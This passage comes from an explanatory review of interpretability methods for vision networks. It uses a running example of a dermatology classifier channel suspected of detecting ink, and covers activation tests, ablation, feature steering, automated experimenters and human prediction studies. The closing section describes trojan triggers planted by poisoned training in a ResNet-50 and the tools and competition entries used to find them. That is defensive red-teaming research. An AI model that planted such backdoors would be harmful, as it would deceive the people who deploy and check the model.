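4. Compute the activation rate, which is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more than 99% of real photographs do.

For one neuron, the names "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" seemed to fit the top images equally well. The test distinguished between them, with an activation rate of 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards".

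No people took part. On the classifier ResNet-50, the names averaged 86.29%, against 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. But the first figure is inflated, because the program discards names that score below the initial average and then averages the rest. If four names score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, dropping the lower two raises the average from 50% to 70% without improving any name. Without this step the method scored 72.87%, which is a fairer figure to compare, although it still excludes neurons with no clear preference. Testing the remaining names on newly generated images would give a cleaner estimate.

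The activation rate also can't show that a name is too narrow. A neuron that responds to any fur would score highly for "curly dense coat". For the ink channel, the engineer should also generate near misses, such as purple bruises and dark hairs, and predict that the channel won't respond to them.

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used models of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys to test descriptions of what excites and what suppresses each neuron. A language model wrote the descriptions, and an image generator turned them into pictures. In area V4, pictures of the exciting features drove 96.1% of 205 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Pictures of the suppressing features drove 97.6% of the neurons below the 5th percentile. In V1, an earlier visual area, the suppressing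 pictures did this for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because the simple patterns V1 neurons respond to are hard to describe in words. All these responses are the models' predictions and still need to be confirmed in living animals.

Generated images are less reliable for unusual subjects. When Ji and colleagues switched from everyday scenes to satellite photographs, the average activation rate fell from 84.40% to 75.45%, and the generated images looked visibly different from real aerial views. Close-ups of skin lesions could well present similar problems.

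Automatic erasure can change more than the concept being removed. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ask an image model to remove a concept and leave everything else unchanged. One of their examples removes "sphericity" from a golf ball, which is impossible without changing the ball. They check the edits by testing whether the classifier's confidence falls in step with the concept's measured importance. That check is less useful for the ink, because the purpose of the test is to find out whether the network relies on ink. A dermatologist should first review the edited photographs and reject any that no longer look like skin.

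### Changing the unit's activation

So far nothing shows that the network uses the channel. To test whether it does, the engineer sets the channel to zero while the network processes the inked photographs, and records how far the malignancy score falls. She does the same with other channels of similar activation, since removing almost any channel may shift the score. She should also try setting the channel to its average value, in case zero is an abnormal value for it.

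If the score falls much further for this channel than for the others, the network uses this channel. She still can't say that the network uses it *for ink*, particularly after the erasure test. A reading is better supported when it predicts which outputs will get worse. Ji and colleagues removed a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives.

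Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers do this kind of testing on CLIP. Seven of them had never changed a model's activations before. Their tool, SemanticLens, listed sparse autoencoder features by their estimated contribution to a prediction, with example images for each. A slider $m$ then changed a feature's activation $a$ to

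$$a' = a(1 + m)$$

so that −1 removed the feature and 1 doubled it. In one task, text written over an image had fooled the model. In the other, swapping a man for a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. The participants first worked without the slider and then with it. Their judgement did feed back into the experiment, though nobody synthesised images.

All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. Seven recognised the text problem and all eight recognised the gender bias. Before they had the slider, two participants strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded.

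That seems a healthier basis for trust, but one participant went too far and called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis". Another fixed the text error on the fourth attempt without having recognised the problem or found the responsible feature. So a person can improve a prediction with the wrong reading or none. Seven of the eight participants mostly suppressed suspicious features, and only two tried amplifying the right ones. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the tool encouraged this because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

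The study shows that practitioners can learn this way of testing in a session of about 40 minutes. Everyone used the slider second, after some practice, so the study can't show how much it helped. The faults were also easy to spot in the pictures. Five participants volunteered limits to their causal claims, and three worried that changing one feature might disturb others. Only one understood what the slider did mathematically.

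The paper also describes a real case similar to the ink example. Someone had overlaid the word "regular" on a picture of a melanoma, and a medical version of CLIP misclassified it. The feature that contributed most to the error responded to text, and switching it off restored the correct class. An engineer would still want to repeat this on many photographs and check that switching the feature off doesn't worsen results on photographs without text.

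An engineer can also change a feature and look at a picture of the result instead of a prediction. In Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, the vision model holds a list of numbers $h$ for each patch of the image. The program changes it to

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z\, w$$

where $z$ is how active the sparse autoencoder feature is in that patch, $w$ is the feature's direction, and $\gamma$ scales the activation. It changes only the patches where the feature is most active, and a decoder network turns the result back into an image. For one bird feature, the exemplars left it unclear whether the feature concerned pale tail feathers, the tail's pose or flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter and left the pose alone, which pointed to the colour.

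To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra pairs of unseen photographs and asked which one activated a feature more. They used 1,000 features from each of four datasets, with five pairs per feature, and two vision models. Here are the results for bird photographs and DINOv3:

| Evidence the evaluator saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% |
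| Strongly activating images | 66.3% |
| Strongly activating images and reconstructions | 68.2% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% |

Adding the reconstructions to both sets of photographs gained 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, and lost 0.7 in the eighth. The effect is probably real but small. Adding weakly activating photographs gained roughly 2 to 7 points and needs no decoder, so the engineer should show the dermatologists some of those photographs first. People might not benefit in the same way as a language model.

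These reconstructions are mainly evidence of what a feature means, and much less of whether the network uses it for a decision. Because the decoder was built to produce realistic pictures, it also acts as another image prior. When Gu and colleagues passed the reconstructed images back through the vision model, the patch features had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features that summarise the whole image, which the program changes by combining many patch features, had done so 87.0% of the time.

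### Checking what later layers do with the feature

A unit can affect the output for reasons unrelated to the expert's label, so the last test examines how later layers use the feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that the curve neurons detect curves. One is that the curve neurons feed into neurons that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and that these neurons use them in the expected way. If the curve neurons had fed mainly into fur detectors, the reading would have been doubtful.

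Another argument starts from the weights that build the curve neurons. Earlier curve detectors feed into later ones through positive weights laid out along the shape of a curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) understood this well enough to set the weights of a small network by hand. The handmade neurons respond to drawn curves much as the learned ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for their account, because a wrong one would be unlikely to reproduce the behaviour.

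Olah and colleagues also count feature visualization as causal evidence because, they argue, everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. This is an overstatement, since priors and starting images also add content. None of the seven arguments involves switching off a curve neuron and checking how the classification changes. Together they provide excellent evidence that these neurons detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 needs them to classify images.

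For the ink channel, the engineer can measure how much of the ink's effect passes through the channel. Suppose that erasing the ink lowers the malignancy score by 0.20 on average. She erases it again but holds the channel at the value it had when the ink was there, and the score falls by only 0.16. About 0.04, or a fifth of the effect, seems to depend on this channel, and the rest passes through other parts of the network. The shares needn't add up exactly, because channels can interact. Switching off this one channel would therefore leave most of the network's reliance on ink in place.

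### What an automated experimenter can take over

This testing is slow, and a network has thousands of channels. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that runs such experiments itself. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write short programs that call a set of tools. It usually starts with the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most and forms a hypothesis. It then generates or edits images to test the hypothesis and revises it based on the activations. For a unit that seems to detect bow ties, it might put one on a child and one on a pet, then replace the tie with a plain shirt.

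The researchers tested MAIA on artificial units whose correct description they knew. Human judges saw the correct description and two candidates, and chose the closer candidate. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an older program that only describes exemplars, in 73% of comparisons. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53%, and the expert's to MILAN's in 83%, so MAIA was roughly level with the experts on these units. The experts used the same tools as MAIA and decided which images to test next, which few studies have let people do, but they did this through written prompts rather than gradient ascent. The units detected only simple things such as stripes, and the experts described only a quarter of the units.

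MAIA also helped with spurious features. A classifier had learned to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own typical background, and the test pictures paired breeds and backgrounds differently. MAIA examined 50 units and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the dog rather than the background. A simple classifier trained on those 22 was 83.7% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the original model and 75.7% for 22 units that a standard statistical method had chosen from the same unbalanced data. With balanced data, that method reached 86.5%, so MAIA is most useful when balanced data isn't available.

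Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA tends to confirm its own hypotheses and draw conclusions from small samples, as human experimenters also do. To counter confirmation bias, it can have a new instance of GPT-4V, given no information about the experiment, describe the images. The image tools also sometimes failed to follow instructions, especially instructions to remove something, and the ink test requires removal.

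Later systems have kept MAIA's basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools with a newer language model, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label sparse autoencoder features, prompting it to conclude after 25 rounds. The *AnyBottle* instructions recommend experiments of one to three prompts or edits, which is enough when searching for a reading but too few to test one. If a unit fires on all three images, its true firing rate could still be as low as about 37%.

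GPT-4V is far weaker than current models, so the 2024 results probably understate what an automated experimenter can do now. A current system could reasonably take over the repetitive work on the ink channel, such as making hundreds of edits, running near misses and controls, and keeping the log. It could also screen every other channel for ink. The dermatologists would still have to check that the edited skin looks real and decide whether the feature should count towards a diagnosis. There may also be faults that the system doesn't find, because it tests only edits that it proposes and that its tools can draw.

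### What to do after a failed test

The ink reading has failed, and the photographs that contradict it are the best place to look for a better one. The engineer shows the dermatologists the 56 photographs on which the channel still fired after the erasure, the 30 without ink on which it fired, and the 20 with ink on which it did not.

They *revise* the reading if one description fits nearly all the cases. Suppose most of the 56 and the 30 show a very dark lesion with a sharp border, while the 20 show pale lesions with faint pen marks. The new reading is "a sharp dark edge against paler skin". If doctors tend to mark dark lesions before removing them, this explains why the channel's activation was correlated with ink. It also explains the 24 photographs, where a heavy pen stroke may have supplied the edge.

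They *split* the unit if the photographs fall into groups with nothing in common, such as pen strokes and air bubbles. The engineer can then write a reading for each group, or look for sparse autoencoder directions that separate the groups, and test each reading or direction separately. A broad name such as "dark things" would cover both groups but would not help much in predicting which images activate the unit.

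If no description does clearly better than guessing, they *reject* the reading without replacing it, and the engineer records the unit as unexplained. This is useful because it stops others from relying on the old name.

The engineer has to test a revised or split reading on new photographs, because the dermatologists fitted it to the old ones. Each retry is also another chance to pass by luck. If a worthless reading has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of five such readings will pass about 23% of the time. So the engineer should log every attempt and keep one set of photographs unused until the final test.

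Suppose she softens the dark edges in 80 new photographs on which the channel fires, and it stops firing on 66. When she blurs the same amount of plain skin instead, it stops firing on 5. The revised reading passes the test, and the dermatologists now have a different question to answer, because they do look at a lesion's border when they make a diagnosis. The network's reliance on ink is still a fault, but most of it lies in other channels, where the engineer has to look for it.

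## Measuring what people learn from the images

The dermatologists' first reading of the suspicious channel was wrong, although they had studied its images and agreed on what they saw. Researchers measure how much people learn from such images by showing them a unit's images and having them predict how the unit will respond to something new. If the images help, people who have seen them should predict better than people who haven't. In all the experiments below, participants judged finished images, and their answers did not influence the search.

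### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested units inside a network, whereas earlier studies had asked people only about a network's final decisions.

A participant sat in a dark room with her chin on a rest. The right side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1, and the left side showed nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from near the top of the channel's ranking and one from near the bottom. She had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. She answered by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also recorded her confidence, and the screen then showed her the correct answer. For lay participants, the researchers described the images on the right as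 the "favorite images" of a computer program.

The images at the sides were synthesised with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues in some trials, were photographs in others, and were absent in the rest. Ten people worked through 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no images at the sides. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images. They did only slightly better on channels hand-picked for their readable images than on random ones.

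Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a baseline and were surprised that they helped participants more than the synthetic images did. One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the two images in the middle were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues (2020) say in a web summary of the study that the question comes down to which of the two looks more similar to the images on the right. A participant could therefore match a dog to nine other dogs without knowing whether the channel responds to ears, fur or grass. The researchers reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. That reply is fair if the goal is prediction, but it doesn't show that participants had identified the feature.

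A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the display. With a single strongly activating image and nothing on the left, participants were right 65% of the time with a synthesised image (64% in the body of the paper) and 73% with a photograph. With the full display of 18 images, they were right 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. Participants did better with photographs in all four layouts tested. Their score for synthesised images in the full display was ten points lower than in the first experiment, which used different channels and mostly different conditions. The advantage of photographs is therefore a more dependable finding than any single percentage.

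### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is hidden

Olah and colleagues argue that synthesised images isolate the causes of a response. If so, someone who has seen the images should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with crowd workers.

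In this task, a participant saw nine reference images on the left and a photograph that strongly activated the channel on the right, with two copies of the photograph below it. A plain square covered 16% of each copy, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The participant had to pick the copy that the machine "favored" more. If the photograph showed a dog, matching it to dogs in the reference images wouldn't help, because both copies showed the same dog.

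Each of five groups had 50 people, and each person answered 18 trials, one per channel:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesised images | 68% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthesised images, or nine photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

Over 18 trials, the increase from 60% to 68% is about one and a half more correct answers. Even that may overstate how much the images helped, since simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

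The photographs' lead disappeared in this task. Some of that earlier lead probably came from overall resemblance between photographs, which the occlusion task removes. The change of participants doesn't explain the result, because Zimmermann and colleagues first repeated the 2020 experiment with crowd workers and got the same result as in the laboratory. The task is also rather coarse, since a square of fixed size can cover several features or only part of one. Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation, and a finer test might show a difference between the kinds of image.

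The study does undermine the claim that synthesised images give people a special understanding of causes. It also tested the mixture of photographs and synthesised images that many researchers use, and found no gain over either kind alone.

### Nine networks, and a program instead of participants

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, the same group (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the 2020 trial to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They collected over 130,000 answers from crowd workers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

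With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Photographs also beat synthesised images for all seven networks on which the researchers tried both. The program had tuned each unit's synthesised images to activate it at least as strongly as any photograph did, so weak activation doesn't explain the result. The researchers made no synthesised images for the two vision transformers, because they knew of no method they could justify. One of the seven networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and its synthesised images helped people clearly more than those of the ordinary version, though still less than photographs did.

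The researchers then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. They left the reference images unchanged. A photograph at the 99th percentile ranks around 12,800th among the roughly 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set, so it still activates the unit more than nearly all others. Yet accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. People had learned what the most extreme photographs look like but little about the rest. This would be a serious limitation for the skin-lesion channel, because nearly all of the hospital's photographs lie below the 99th percentile.

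Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tested LPIPS, an existing measure that estimates how alike two images look to people. On the same trials the participants saw, LPIPS agreed with their choices for the early layers of ResNet-50. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) presented the Machine Interpretability Score, which needs no participants and correlates well with the human scores. According to the paper's accompanying web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the 2023 ranking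 of networks.

Such a score is useful for screening thousands of units. But a similarity model only compares pictures, without identifying the feature they share. If that is enough to reproduce people's scores, people may have been solving the trials in much the same way. Because the researchers judged the measure by its agreement with human scores, any fault in those scores will tend to carry over to the measure.

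### The control experiment of 2026

A few of the participants in 2020 had pointed out one such fault in interviews with Borowski and colleagues. They said that the images on the left had been a crucial clue. If one of the two photographs in the middle clearly belonged with those images, the other had to be the answer. For example, if the images on the left show corn and so does one of the photographs, a participant can choose the other photograph without any idea of what the channel responds to.

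The control experiment by Colin and colleagues, described earlier, measured how well this works when the most activating images are replaced with uninformative ones, photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (interval 51.3% to 55.9%).

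The shortcut therefore works better for some networks than for others, which is a problem when ranking them. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead with 26.4 points (they print 27) to ResNet-50's 23.

The reversal is less secure than it looks, however. Subtraction ignores the fact that a network with a higher baseline has less room above it. One could instead ask what share of the available room participants covered, as Cohen's kappa does for agreement:

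$$\frac{0.83 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.575 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} \approx 0.569$$

By this calculation the two networks are level. Subtraction leaves them 3.4 points apart, but the two baselines alone give that difference a margin of error of about 3 points, and any uncertainty in the original scores would add to it. The sensible conclusion is that the earlier data can't show which of the two is easier to interpret. The ranking of the other seven networks is also in doubt, because their baselines haven't been measured. The broader 2023 finding that larger networks showed no clear gain has lost some support too, though the control experiment doesn't suggest that they did gain.

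### Where a feature fires and what it is

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that gave participants no incorrect option to eliminate. Both tasks used the display described earlier, with a MACO image, nine photographs and their heatmaps for each sparse autoencoder feature. The welcome screen included a warning that the computer-generated image could look bizarre.

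In the "where" task, a participant saw a new photograph and clicked on the spot where she expected the feature to fire. The researchers compared her click with a heatmap of that photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap that is cooler than the spot she clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share that is cooler than the heatmap's average. Her score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

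Suppose a feature fires on a bird's head, and 80% of the heatmap is cooler than average. A click on a spot hotter than 90% of the heatmap scores 0.75, and a click on a spot hotter than 40% of it scores 0.25. A spot of average heat always scores 0.5, no matter how concentrated the feature is.

A random click doesn't generally score 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Averaged over the whole picture, it scores $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.35 for the bird's head and 0.5 for a feature with $p_\mu = 0.5$. This slightly disadvantages models with concentrated features. A more practical worry is that people tend to click on the main object, where many features fire anyway, rather than at random. The occlusion study had a group with no reference images, which scored 60%, and the "where" task would have benefited from such a group too.

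In the "what" task, participants described the feature and rated their confidence, and the researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for mismatched descriptions.

The study compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, with four foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large collections of images. All four are about the size of ViT-B. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives median scores, except for confidence, where it gives average ratings.

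| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the "where", plausibility and agreement measures. Models that did well on one task mostly did well on the other, which suggests that the tasks measure something stable about the features.

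The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the method used to draw the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8%, but DINOv3 reached 72.4% and CLIP 72.2%. Its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. These foundation models are still probably no easier to interpret than ViT-B, and DINOv2 and SigLIP look clearly harder.

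The choice of sparse autoencoder seems to matter less. The researchers trained a second one for each model from a different random start, and between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the original features had a close match in the second. Keeping only the matched features changed no model's "where" score by more than 3.3 points.

Models whose features fired in small, confined regions scored higher on both tasks. This makes sense because a feature that fires only on a beak gives people something to point at and name. These models did well under a score that penalises random clicks more for such features, so the scoring rule doesn't explain their advantage. Models that group things into broad categories as people do also scored higher, although with only six models it is hard to separate the two influences. Interpretability had no significant correlation with performance on standard vision tasks,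 but its correlations with classification accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, and six models are too few to rule out a trade-off.

### Confidence and expertise

How well people's confidence predicts their accuracy depends on the kind of reference image. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues compared people's most confident answers with their least confident ones. With photographs as references, the confident answers were more often correct for almost every network. With synthesised images, this was true for at most two networks. Participants were also less confident overall with synthesised images, so they sensed that these were harder.

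The 2026 results for descriptions are similar. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). DINOv2's features produced the most confidence but the least agreement, and DINOv2 also came last on the "where" task. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations, and this may be partly because people feel they understand the features.

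Expertise in neural networks made little difference. The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues included ten people who knew convolutional networks and 13 who did not, and found no significant difference between the two groups. In the occlusion study, the experts were the two lead authors, who had designed the task and still did only 1% to 6% better than the crowd workers. With groups this small, a modest advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

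The experts in these studies knew about networks, and the units responded to things that everybody can recognise, such as dogs and stripes. Knowledge of the subject should matter more for features that only a specialist has learned to see, so a dermatologist may still be better than other people at reading images from a skin-lesion network.

The feedback after each trial may also have narrowed the gap. Lay participants told Borowski and colleagues that it helped them learn new strategies. In the main trials, they couldn't learn much from it about a particular channel, since the next trial usually concerned a different one, but they could learn how to do well in general, including by ruling out the photograph that matches the wrong side.

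### What remains of the case for photographs

The best evidence that photographs teach people more than synthesised images now comes from the layouts without least activating images. The left side was empty, so participants couldn't use it to rule out an answer, and photographs still led by 73% to 65%. The much larger lead in the full display, 91% to 72%, may partly reflect participants ruling out answers that resembled the images on the left. Corn in a photograph on the left is easy to recognise in another photograph, while a synthesised image of what least activates the channel may be hard to match with anything. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so we don't yet know how much of each score to discount.

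The remaining lead for photographs is also limited to one task, predicting how a unit responds to extreme photographs. When people had to predict which part of a photograph mattered, synthesised images and photographs were equally useful. The older claim that photographs are simply better is therefore too strong, but there is even less support for the claim that synthesised images are better. An engineer who can show only one kind should show photographs, which are also much easier to produce.

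These comparisons all used the 2017 method or close variants of it, and newer methods might do better. The studies of MACO and VITAL gave people similar prediction tasks and found that both methods improved on the 2017 images. But they compared synthesised images only with one another or with no images, so they don't show whether either method beats a good set of photographs. The 2026 study used MACO but can't answer this either, because every participant saw synthesised images and photographs together, and any benefit may have come entirely from the photographs.

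A direct test would show one group photographs and heatmaps, and another group the same display plus a synthesised image. It should leave out the least activating images, include a group that sees no references, and draw some test photographs from the middle of the unit's range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 68%, the test would need about 560 independent answers from each group. Crowd workers can supply that many across hundreds of units, but two dermatologists looking at one channel can't. The engineer could use results from other networks to decide which images to show the dermatologists, but she would still have to use interventions to check what they say about her channel.

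## Finding planted faults and spurious features

The engineer suspected ink before she generated any images. Often nobody suspects a particular fault, and researchers hope the images will reveal one. The prediction experiments can't show whether this works, because their participants never had to notice that anything was wrong. To measure it, researchers start with networks in which they have deliberately planted faults.

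### Twelve planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults, which security researchers call trojans, in a ResNet-50. They trained the network further on partly altered data so that each trojan made it give a wrong label when a certain feature, the trigger, was present. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would reveal little sign of the trojans.

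Four of the triggers were small patches stuck onto a photograph, such as a smiley face. Four were styles, which repaint the whole photograph in a texture such as elephant skin. The last four were everyday objects, such as a fork. The network classified photographs containing a fork as cicadas 31% of the time. Casper and colleagues compare this to how networks learn to associate forks with food during ordinary training.

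They compared nine tools for making images that might reveal the triggers. Four were versions of feature visualization, which drew the image with either the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or a small drawing network. Each version maximised either the output for the class the fault led to or the ten hidden neurons that most influenced that output. TABOR, a tool from security research, tries to reconstruct the trigger directly.

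Three more tools search for adversarial patches, which are small images that make the network predict the target class when pasted into many different photographs. One adjusts the patch's pixels, one adjusts a generator network's internal activations, and one retrains the generator to produce many patches. The ninth tool, SNAFUE, looks for real images that the network represents nearly the same way as the generator's patches.

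A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each fault they saw ten images per tool and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. They judged finished images, and their answers did not influence any search. This table averages the percentage of correct answers within each kind of fault:

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
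|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| 2017 method, hidden neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| 2017 method, class output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Drawing network, hidden neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Drawing network, class output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Patch made of pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patch from a generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patch from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
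| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People found the right answer less than half the time with every tool. With the 2017 images, they did no better than guessing, although similar images had helped people in the prediction experiments.

Part of the reason may be that a class output has more than one peak. Suppose the "bucket" output scores 20 for a picture of a bucket and 12 for a picture of an apple, the planted trigger. A search for the highest score draws a bucket and misses the apple. If the program subtracts 10 from the score of anything that looks like a bucket, the bucket drops to 10 and the search draws an apple instead.

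How firmly the network had learned a fault didn't determine how easily people found it. People found the objects most easily and the styles hardly at all, even though the object faults worked on only 31% to 43% of photographs containing the object, while the styles worked on at least 82% of the photographs to which the researchers applied them. Objects such as forks were probably easier to find because they have names and outlines. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the answer options were words for objects and pictures for patches and styles.

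Some images misled people badly. Only one person in 100 chose the right answer from the retrained generator's images for the fork fault, compared with 98 in 100 for the other generator's images. If people had been guessing, only about one in 40,000 groups of 100 would have had one or fewer correct answers, so the images must have pointed people to a particular wrong option. An engineer who saw only those images could have confidently reported the wrong fault.

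A tool that produces poor images can also appear to succeed. The three weakest tools overall scored 28%, 30% and 35% for the jaguar style, well above chance. Perhaps people who saw meaningless speckle chose the spotted option. A group that answered without images would have settled this.

Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together, since different priors reveal different things, but more tools help only if people can tell which images to trust. If people had known the best tool for each fault in advance, the average score would have been 72%. Those who saw all nine sets of images scored 49%, too close to the best single tool's 47% to count as an improvement. For elephant skin, 43% of people answered correctly with the retrained generator alone, compared with 4% with all nine tools together.

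The alternatives were not obviously better. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on photographs that already contained a planted patch, and only one consistently located the patch better than a simple edge detector. They also ran the multiple-choice test with CLIP, whose average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21% for every tool. A current model would probably do better.

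### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports how other researchers did on the same network. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to submit ten images or texts for each of the 12 faults, and 100 contractors would try to identify the triggers from them. The score to beat was 49%. Yun's team set a new record with a refined version of the retrained generator.

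The second challenge was closer to real debugging. The network had four more faults that the organisers had kept secret, and entrants had to name the object that triggered each one without a list of options. These were their guesses:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
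| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is impressive for faults that worked on only 18% to 40% of photographs. The entrants were researchers who knew their own tools well and could use any method, so the result is weak evidence of what a newcomer would find. They also knew that there were four faults and that everyday objects triggered them.

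The two entries that found all four also had a kind of help that is rarely available. Both compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, turns the name of a concept into a direction $v$ in the network's activation space and computes

$$S_c(v) = \nabla f_c(h) \cdot v$$

where $h$ holds the activations and $f_c$ is the score for class $c$. The result estimates how fast the score would rise if the activations moved towards the concept. The program then ranks concepts by how much larger this number is in the faulty network. If "drumstick" scores 0.8 for the class "drum" in both networks, the difference is zero and it drops out. If "carrot" scores 0.5 in the faulty network and zero in the clean one, it rises to the top.

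Comparison with a clean network can reveal a planted fault because the clean network doesn't have it. A spurious feature learned from the training photographs would probably be in both networks, since they share those photographs, and the subtraction would remove it. To find a spurious ink feature this way, an engineer would need a network trained on photographs without ink.

TextCAVs also lets an expert work interactively, typing in concepts as she thinks of them and seeing how sensitive the network is to each. She would choose the next test but would not steer any image. In the automatic version, a language model supplied the list of concepts.

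The other entries had to deal with the bucket problem. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 both discourage images that resemble the target class. Prototype Generation, which uses a very weak prior, reports that maximising the class score tended to hide planted triggers behind features the network had learned from ordinary training. This tendency was still visible in its images after a change to the objective.

FEUD adds a caption to each image, and Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) lists the captions. The caption for the sandwich fault describes a hamburger with lettuce and tomato, which is close enough to identify the fault. The caption for the apple describes someone holding "a blue and green object", which most readers would not recognize as an apple.

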